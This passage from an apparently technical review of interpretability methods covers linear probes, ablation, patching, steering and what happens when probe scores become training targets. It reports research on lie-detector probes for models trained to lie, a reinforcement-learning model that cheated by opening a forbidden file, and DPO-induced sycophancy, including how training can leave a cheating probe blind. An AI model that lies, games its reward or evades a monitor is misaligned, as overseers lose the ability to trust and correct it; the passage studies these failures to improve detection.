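where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance.

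Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One direction has a variance of 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. Another is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Its covariance with the target will typically be about 0.00001 by chance, which gives it a weight of 0.00001/0.000001 = 10. The probe points almost entirely along the noise, at 87° to the useful direction. Its predictions are only slightly worse, because the noise activations are so small that a weight of 10 changes the predictions by only about 0.01. A ridge penalty of λ = 100 reduces the weight on the noise to about 0.001 and lowers the weight on the useful direction only to 0.495.

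Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for people's years of birth. The unregularised probe had an error of 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on new names, while a regularised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Testing on new names therefore revealed that the unregularised probe had overfitted. Held-out data did not reveal the unregularised probe's failure in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task. Its held-out error there was about a tenth of the regularised probe's, yet changing the activations along the directions it had found barely affected the output.

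*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) varied the regularisation of a probe that reads a model's true-or-false answers. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000, but the features with the largest weights changed. Anyone interpreting a probe's direction should therefore check that it stays similar across reasonable settings.

### When two properties always coincide

None of these controls helps if the labels are ambiguous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. A language model learns a secret bit, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial in the test.

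Suppose we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. In every example, the true bit is also the answer that the game requires. A probe for the required answer would have the same labels, so training would produce exactly the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. We couldn't tell which property the probe follows by testing it on more ally conversations, because the two properties coincide there as well.

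With rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the truth. At the model's final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, which means 0.994 for the required answer. But a probe that Jayabahu trained on ally and rival conversations together ranked the same trials perfectly by the truth, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all three training runs. Someone who took the ally-trained probe for a truth probe might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

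The activations must contain some trace of the bit that this second probe can read, beyond the required answer and the speaker's role. The bit's true value equals the required answer for allies and the opposite for rivals, and no linear function of those two features can express that rule.

Aliasing does not always produce the wrong probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes trained on ally trials still followed the truth on rival trials in both models, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

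The recovery also has limits. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of lying, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may only be reading a copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu had Gemma work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, though Gemma did not lie reliably in this test.

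### Testing probes on a different format

Properties often coincide less perfectly in real training data, but a probe may still learn the wrong one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes and a version of one that they adapted to chat. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and checked whether the probes could distinguish the characters' false answers from the models' normal, true ones.

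At first, every false answer followed a prompt to play a character and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the character prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. For example, a model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers attributed to it were (13) and [11]. The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

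| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

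The first four probes look about equally good in the first column but differ in the second. In the third, all four rank the answers almost backwards, which suggests that they partly track obedience.

The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data include cases where a false answer is the obedient one, which breaks the link between truth and obedience. As they acknowledge, its perfect score in the third column is therefore unsurprising. Its score when both answers follow the same character prompt is better evidence, because the probe's training data contained no such characters. There are probably other undiscovered confounders. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' confounder tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

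Restricting a probe to a subspace of the representation may help when better training data are unavailable. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) limits a deception probe to a few principal components and finds that a language model can partly identify which components will transfer to other datasets.

### Why simple features take up more variance

A probe can find only the properties researchers think to look for. Without a list of candidates, they often start with the directions of greatest variance, which favours simple features. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the easy feature accounted for about ten times as much variance as the equally important hard one. A probe for the hard feature would have succeeded, but researchers looking only at the largest components would have had no reason to try one.

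The 2024 experiments traced this bias to two main causes, one of which is the order of learning. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close.

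The other cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in more ways. For example, it can compute "X or Y, but not both" by computing "X or Y" and ruling out "X and Y", or by detecting "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. These methods produce different intermediate activations, so the variance spreads over several patterns instead of a single direction for the finished feature. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted every pattern of the complex feature's inputs and also trained that feature first.

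Frequency had a similar effect. A feature present in 10% of the examples accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in half, although the network learned both perfectly. The bias towards simple features is not universal. In one experiment with ResNet image classifiers, shape accounted for more variance than colour, even though shape was harder to learn.

These biases can also distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained only on hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. The biases can also affect probes, because a penalty that suppresses noise in low-variance directions suppresses any useful signal there too.

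### Computing with encrypted numbers

A probe can fail to find information that a system contains and uses. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. At each step, the system produces an encrypted result that decrypts to what the ordinary computation would have produced.

A toy version of this encryption can handle addition. It encrypts each number by adding a secret random key and keeping the last two digits. With keys 58 and 91, the numbers 3 and 4 become 61 and 95. A machine that adds these and keeps the last two digits gets 56. The keys add up to 149, whose last two digits are 49, and subtracting 49 from 56 gives 7. The machine has added 3 and 4, but no probe could read either number from 61 and 95 alone. Real schemes are far more complicated and allow arbitrary calculations.

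Lampinen and colleagues offer homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. They note that it is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits may push brains and trained networks towards more readable formats. The example shows that a system can compute without readable geometry, but gives no reason to think ordinary networks usually do.

### Predicting performance after fine-tuning

Readability can be valuable in itself for predicting how well a network will learn something new. Fine-tuning can use information that the network currently ignores, and this should be easier if the information is already in a convenient form. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this.

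In one study, researchers pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news articles by topic. Models with more weight decay generally had higher probing accuracy at every layer. They also tended to do better after fine-tuning on tasks such as mathematics and medical questions, unless the weight decay was so high that it spoiled pretraining.

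Probing accuracy at each model's best layer had a strong positive correlation with average performance after fine-tuning. The usual measure, loss on held-out pretraining text, was a less reliable guide. Among OLMo-2 models with long pretraining, the one with a weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest loss, 2.609, but the models with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning, despite losses of 2.621 and 2.706.

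The probes did not test for the skills the models later learned, so they seem to have picked up some general quality of the representations. Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can refine features that are already easy to separate instead of learning them from scratch, but they describe this explanation as correlational. Weight decay also reduced overfitting and lowered the rank of the attention matrices, either of which might have helped the models learn. The sample is also small, with 32 fine-tuned models in five groups of three to ten. Because the models within a group differed only in weight decay, the correlation may not hold for models that differ in data or architecture.

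## Can interventions show whether the network uses a geometric feature?

A probe can read information that a network never uses, so researchers also intervene. They change the activations at an intermediate layer, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with the original. If the output changes, the later layers depend on something the researchers altered. It is harder to show that this was the feature they meant to change, and that the network uses it without the intervention.

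### Ablation, patching and steering

Let h be the activation vector at one layer, and let d be a vector of length 1, such as a probe's weight vector after scaling. The inner product h · d measures how far h extends along d.

| Intervention | New activation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h · d)d | Sets the value along d to zero |
| Patching | h + (h′ · d − h · d)d | Replaces that value with the one from another input, whose activation is h′ |
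| Steering | h + αd | Adds a chosen amount α along d |

Researchers often ablate to the average value instead of zero, and they can patch the whole vector instead of one direction.

The subtracting network from earlier sections outputs x₁ − x₂, but a probe can also read the sum x₁ + x₂ from its hidden layer. For the hidden vector (5, 3), ablating the direction of the sum, (1, 1)/√2, leaves (1, −1), and the output is still 2. Ablating the direction of the difference, (1, −1)/√2, leaves (4, 4), and the output drops to 0. In this network, ablation correctly shows that the output depends on the difference and not on the sum, even though a probe can read both.

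Ablation and steering can give different results for the same direction. If steering changes the output, moving along the direction is enough to affect behaviour. Ablating the direction may still have little effect if the network has other sources of the same information.

### Deleting what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer. For each property, they trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier did better than always choosing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94%. Because deleting any directions might make BERT's predictions worse, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

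| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

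Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting the probed information harmed BERT's predictions. For instance, a probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, but deleting this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better.

The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and deleted information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers, its predictions got somewhat worse. BERT may therefore use this information in earlier layers but not in the last layer, even though it is still readable there.

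The table also doesn't reliably show which property matters most, because the damage increases with the number of deleted directions in every case. That number ranges from 22 to 738, out of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties for this reason.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the properties, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used either. They then tried mean projection, which deletes only one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for words with that label and the average for all other words. Deleting the 41 directions for grammatical role lowered word accuracy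 from 94.1% to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0%.

This is much better evidence that BERT's last layer uses grammatical role, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. The loss was 87 points in the original experiment, 15 with mean projection, and 7 with LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property.

A good deletion removes all of the target property (completeness, C) and leaves everything else alone (selectivity, S). *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both from 0 to 1 and combines them as 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but scores 0 overall. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45.

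### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

Even if a probe's direction affects the output, its weights may not show which parts of the representation cause the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features, each with a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ that depends on the input.

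The paper ranked these features in two ways. The geometric ranking used |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ lines up with the probe's weights w. The other ranking used the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in fᵢ would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

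The researchers then ablated sets of features by subtracting Σ fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped the answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it for 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time.

Part of that gap comes from selecting the shared features partly for their high estimated effect on the output, a requirement the comparison features did not have to meet. But this does not explain the whole gap, since the top 16 features by gradient alone flipped only 5.4%.

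A fairer comparison is between two sets of 16 features that the researchers chose without looking at the model's answers. The 16 features with the highest |w · dᵢ| flipped 6.1% of answers. The other set, chosen by a procedure that learned to reproduce the probe's score from a few features and how active each one was, flipped 17.6%. Taking activity into account therefore made the probe a much better guide to behaviour than its weights alone, although some of the advantage may come from a larger change along the probe's direction, since the second set changed the probe's score more than twice as much.

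Deleting that entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe had found something the model uses, despite the paper's title. But the flips did not make the model more honest. In one test with 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710. Ablating 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers (about 12%) to "False", and changed 4 of its "False" answers (about 4%) to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablated features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is correct.

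### Readable directions that steer weakly

People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B. They took the average activation at layer 18 for prompts about settled gains and losses, and subtracted the average for prompts about gains and losses still on paper. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt in new examples.

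They then steered along this direction while the model chose how much to bet, up to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how much risk to take. The median change was zero for both choices at every strength they tried. The average bet rose by about 7 francs at a strength of 50 and by about 12 at a strength of −50, although steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects.

Steering's failure to change the bets is only weak evidence that the model represents whether a loss is settled but does not use this when it bets. In a control experiment, steering also hardly changed the model's judgement of whether a loss was settled. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify each scenario as settled or open, steering at a strength of 100 raised the share it called settled only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Walsh and Barkett also steered at only one layer. The unsteered model had not shown the human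 pattern in the first place, so it is unclear what behaviour the direction should have controlled.

The evidence is stronger in Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, because the same method steered well in some cases and badly in others. They computed a vector for each category, such as "part of Japan", and tested whether these vectors could identify the category of new items. To steer the model, they subtracted the vector for an item's own category, added the vector for another, and checked whether this raised the probability the model gave the new category.

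| Items | Llama 3.2 3B: read correctly | Llama 3.2 3B: steered | Qwen3 14B: read correctly | Qwen3 14B: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |

Organisms were easier to read than locations in Qwen3 14B but much harder to steer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a method fitted to one domain could often identify categories in another, but steering mostly failed there. The settings were tuned for each model, not for each domain, so a different steering strength might have improved some of the low figures.

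In Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked in 56% of cases, while random changes of the same size worked in 0.14%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the successes. Some edits also changed related answers to match. After an edit moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia as its region, and Africa over Asia as its continent. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the category than a change of country alone, because the edit might only have made the word "Morocco" more likely.

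### Steering the output language

A direction that separates two languages in a network's activations can also strongly affect its output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took the principal component that best separated two languages at each layer and steered along it in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts from almost nothing to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random change of the same size. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, and between Chinese and Spanish.

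Qwen's replies to Chinese prompts normally contained 89% Chinese characters. Ablating the language direction in the early or middle layers barely changed this, but ablating it at the last layer reduced the figure to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is useful for controlling language but is probably only part of how the model represents it.

Too much steering ruined the output. On 200 school science questions, Qwen's accuracy was 92% without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered accuracy to 80.5%, though badly formatted answers caused much of the drop. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, so it would have seemed the most successful if only the language had been measured.

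### Angle matters more than length in later layers

Interventions can also test a general geometric property, such as the angle between two activation vectors. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, first compared the angles between activation vectors with the similarity of the model's next-word predictions. In the later layers of three models, vectors separated by smaller angles tended to produce more similar predictions. Ordinary distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, was a poor indicator of how similar the predictions were.

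They then gave the models problems such as "Four months from January is". Changing the representation of the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the one at the last word of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, worked mainly in the last third. To isolate the effect of angle, they turned the vector at the last word towards the average direction for another answer without changing its length. This still changed the answer in the later layers, but changing only the length had almost no effect at any layer.

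The reason may lie in the final step of a language model, which turns the last vector into word scores and then probabilities. Doubling the vector's length doubles all the scores but keeps their order. With only two words, scored 2 and 1, doubling raises the first word's probability from 73% to 88%. Length can therefore change the model's confidence without changing which word is most likely, and models that normalise the vector just before this step remove even that effect.

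The angle is a good case for geometry as a proxy because it predicts behaviour, changing it changes behaviour, and there is a plausible mechanism. The result for length is less conclusive because Haim and McNamee set each vector's length to the average for another answer, which may have been a very small change if the averages were similar.

### When the output changes for the wrong reason

An intervention can create activations that no real input would produce, and the later layers may then respond in ways they normally never do. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods move activations away from their natural distribution. They also constructed a small network in which this shift gives a misleading result.

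The network chooses class A if any of three ReLU units is active, and class B otherwise. Its third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Natural inputs from class A have hidden vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those from class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units read these vectors. The third outputs zero for all four, so the network recognises class A by the other two. Suppose we steer the first class B vector by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network switches to class A. But only the third unit is active, so the steering worked through a unit that plays no role in recognising natural inputs from class A.

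Unnatural activations are harmless for many purposes if they differ from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. However, in a language model with 7 billion parameters, they added a penalty that kept patched activations close to natural ones. This reduced the overall shift without making the patches less effective.

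Patching can mislead in a similar way, even though its values come from real inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that maps an input x to the hidden vector (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries the input to the output.

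Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patch looks like a complete success, but the difference in h₁, which has no effect by itself, has activated h₂, which normally carries no signal.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2, in a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. At one layer, patching the activations of the entire feed-forward block (the part that processes each word separately) slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Patching a single direction in the same block reduced that preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

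A result is suspect when patching part of an activation changes the output more than patching all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, for example, patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4, for a total increase of 4.

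Methods that search for the direction with the strongest effect tend to find parts of this kind. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, patching a model's entire last hidden vector had exactly the same effect as replacing the input, but patching a learned direction had three times that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of patching the entire vector, instead of rewarding larger effects.

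### When the output does not change

A network may use a direction even though deleting it has no effect. Suppose the output is the larger of h₁ and h₂, and both equal 3. Deleting either one leaves the output at 3, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both reduces it to 0. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in language models. When one attention layer was ablated, another made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

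Later layers can also restore information that researchers have deleted. Elazar and colleagues removed broad part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on later layers. These probes were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A linear deletion can leave nonlinear traces, and later layers can recompute the property from the surrounding words.

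The result of an intervention also depends on the layer and dose. Steering Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and poorly in the early layers. A study that tested only an early layer could have wrongly concluded that the language direction was readable but unused.

### Perpendicular directions can interact

Researchers sometimes assume that two features at right angles can be changed independently. This is true of their values in the activation vector, but not necessarily of their effects on the output. Suppose the output is

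y = h₁ × h₂,

and the hidden vector is (3, 4), so y = 12. Deleting h₁ reduces the output by 12, and so does deleting h₂. Someone who added these effects would credit the two directions with 24, twice the entire output.

Patching has the same problem when the changes are not small. Suppose another input has the hidden vector (5, 6). Patching h₁ alone raises y from 12 to 20, a gain of 8, and patching h₂ alone raises it to 18, a gain of 6. Patching both raises y to 30, a gain of 18, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra 4 comes from the interaction between the two changes, and measuring the angle between the directions would not reveal it.

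Interactions can also hide a strong effect. Adding 1 to h₁ raises the output by 4 when h₂ is 4, lowers it by 4 when h₂ is −4, and does nothing when h₂ is 0. If positive and negative values of h₂ are equally common, the average effect of steering h₁ is zero, although the network uses h₁ for almost every input. Such multiplication is common in language models because attention multiplies activations from different words. An average over many prompts can therefore miss a feature whose effect depends on context. Looking at the effect on each prompt separately helps, as does changing two features at once.

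## What happens when a geometric measure becomes a training target?

The interventions in the previous section changed a network's activations for one run without changing its weights. Training on a geometric measure changes the weights, so it affects activations in every later run. Such training helped when Zeng and Wang made directions more parallel, but often did harm when Rudman and Eickhoff raised isotropy. Neither result shows whether the measure is still a good guide to behaviour after training has changed its value.

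### Random numbers with a near-perfect score

One can optimise a similarity score without using a network. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with tables of brain recordings from five experiments on monkeys. For each table, they made a table of random numbers of the same size, then used gradient descent to adjust those numbers until the similarity score between the two tables was close to 1. During the optimisation, they tested how well a linear classifier could read a fact about the experiment from the artificial table.

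| Brain area | What the classifier had to read |
|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | Whether the animal had to attend to colour or motion |
| Frontal eye field | Whether the animal had to attend to colour or motion |
| Primary motor cortex | Which of eight directions it reached in |
| Inferior temporal cortex | Which of eight kinds of object it saw |
| Visual areas V1 and V2 | Whether it saw a texture or noise |

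With the frontal eye field recordings, the scores for CKA and unregularised linear regression both came close to 1, but the classifier never did nearly as well on the artificial data as on the real data. (Linear regression measures how much of the variance in the recordings the artificial data predicts.) Regression with regularisation and cross-validation had the same problem at some regularisation strengths.

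CKA can get close to 1 this way because it depends mostly on the components with the highest variance. Unregularised regression can score well even when its predictors are noise. The frontal eye field table has 462 rows and 278 columns, so 278 columns of pure noise would predict about 60% of its variance.

Cloos and colleagues also measured the similarity score at which the classifier closed 90% of the gap between chance and its accuracy on the real recordings. For the prefrontal data, this score was below 0.5 on one measure and almost 1 on another. On angular Procrustes, an angle-based version of Procrustes similarity, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal data and 0.8 for the frontal eye field, so a score of 0.7 would be good for the prefrontal data but poor for the frontal eye field.

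Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. A high CKA may well accompany shared information among networks trained on a task, but the optimiser could find data that no such network would produce. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the optimiser, since another method might reach the same score with data from which the classifier could decode more. A CKA of exactly 1 would guarantee shared information, because the artificial data would then be a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the recordings.

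Some scores are harder to raise in this empty way. Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once and found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. They mapped these ranges for the frontal eye field data, so the limits may differ for other data.

### Lowering CKA without losing accuracy

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, moved CKA in the opposite direction. Their method, stitching, feeds activations from the first part of one network through a linear layer into the second part of another. If the combined network works well, the second part can use what the first part produces.

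In one experiment, researchers stitched an image classifier to itself through a linear layer. At first this layer did nothing, so the stitched network was identical to the original and its CKA with the original activations was 1. They then trained only the linear layer, using an objective that rewarded correct classifications and lower CKA. Accuracy stayed essentially the same, but CKA fell below 0.7, which is lower than the average of 0.92 for stitched pairs of separately trained networks of a similar type.

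The second part of the network had not changed, so it could not have compensated for the new geometry the way the readout did in the subtracting network. Training must have changed the representation in ways that hardly affect the later layers. This is causal Goodhart, because changing the score did not correspondingly change the function it was supposed to indicate.

In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues trained the linear layer between two different networks only to improve the stitched network's performance. Performance improved, but CKA fell. This mismatch did not come from optimising CKA, because CKA was not a training target.

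Klabunde and colleagues summarise experiments in which Davari and colleagues set CKA to almost any value they chose, with little change in the networks' behaviour. This is causal Goodhart again, and it would become adversarial Goodhart if a supplier did it to make a changed model look unchanged.

### Penalties and rewards

Developers may well want a model to stop lying or cheating, though they rarely want it to have a particular CKA value. If a probe can detect lying or cheating from the model's activations, developers can use the probe's score as a training signal. Whether the probe still detects the behaviour after training depends a great deal on how they use the score.

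Suppose a language model is equally likely to give a harmful answer, which the probe scores 2, or a harmless one, which the probe scores 0. The average score is 1. It falls to 0.5 if the model gives the harmful answer only a quarter of the time. It also falls to 0.5 if the model still gives the harmful answer half the time but represents it differently, so that the probe scores it 1. The developer wants the first change, but a training objective that contains only the average score does not distinguish between the two.

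Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, separate the two changes mathematically. The gradient of the average score is

E[score × ∇ log π(text)] + E[∇ score of a fixed text],

where π(text) is the probability that the model writes the text. The first term changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes the score that a given text receives. Developers can choose which terms to use:

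- A penalty with an attached score uses both terms. The gradient passes through the probe's score into the activations that the probe reads.
- A reward with a detached score uses only the first term. Training treats the score as a fixed number, like a mark from an outside examiner. The probe still reads the current model, though, so its score for a given text can drift as the weights change.
- A reward from a frozen reader also uses only the first term, but a separate model with fixed weights reads the text. A given text therefore always gets the same score.

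### Reliance and expression

Fel and colleagues call their approach Mechanistic Shaping, and distinguish two kinds of rule a developer might want a model to follow. Expression rules limit how much of a concept appears in the model's outputs or activations, while reliance rules limit how much the concept affects the model's decision. For instance, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender as long as gender does not affect the score. Conversely, a model has to rely on recognising a harmful request to refuse it, but should not express harmful content in its answer.

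To measure reliance, Fel and colleagues take a direction v that represents the concept and ask how the output s changes as the activation z moves along it. The simplest version of their penalty is the average of

(∇s(z) · v)².

The subtracting network's output, h₁ − h₂, has gradient (1, −1). The penalty is 0 for the sum direction, (1, 1)/√2, and 2 for the difference direction, (1, −1)/√2. This matches the earlier result of ablating each direction.

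A direction that is good for detecting a concept is not always good for training. For most experiments, Fel and colleagues used the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. In one comparison on images, training with this direction gave about 90% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with about 80% for the direction of a logistic probe.

### Training a model not to rely on something

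The main test of reliance used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, so the network could fit the labels using the background alone. After ordinary training, the image model DINOv2 had an accuracy of only 51.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. Penalties on reliance at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three seeds.

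Under some penalties, the original background probe kept an AUROC near 1, so the model still represented the background but had stopped using it. Under the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, the probe fell to about chance. This can happen because the concept is gone or because the probe no longer detects it. A new nonlinear probe that Fel and colleagues trained afterwards also performed at about chance, which suggests that the last layer had lost the information altogether. That loss is not a failure if the aim is a classifier that ignores backgrounds.

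A developer who uses only linear probes, even refitted ones, may wrongly conclude that a network has lost information. Fel and colleagues used LEACE to delete linearly decodable information about the background at a middle layer while the network kept training. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, but a refitted nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, so the information was still there.

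The method also worked on chest X-rays, where a model can learn to detect a collapsed lung by spotting the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalties on reliance closed most of this gap, and some did slightly better than balanced data. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

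Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy in language models by how often a model abandons its answer when the user objects. Sycophancy rose sharply when OLMo 3 was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to each prompt. An AI judge found less than 1% of the training examples sycophantic, and removing suspicious examples hardly helped. A penalty on reliance kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved nearly all the gains on other benchmarks. The penalty also produced a mild form of causal Goodhart, as the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but this was easy to repair because a refitted linear probe remained perfect.

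### Training a model not to express something

An experiment on cheating shows the difference between attached and detached scores most clearly. The language model Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could also find a solution by opening a file it had been told not to read. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a probe's score for this behaviour from the reward. With every version of the score, attached or not, the model stopped opening the file and honestly solved 96% to 98% of the problems by the end of training. These figures are averages over three seeds.

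The effect on the probe was very different. Fel and colleagues ran the original model's attempts through each trained model and checked whether the original probe could still detect the forbidden action. After 150 updates, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 with the attached score, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but only to 0.87–0.90 with the others. A refitted linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

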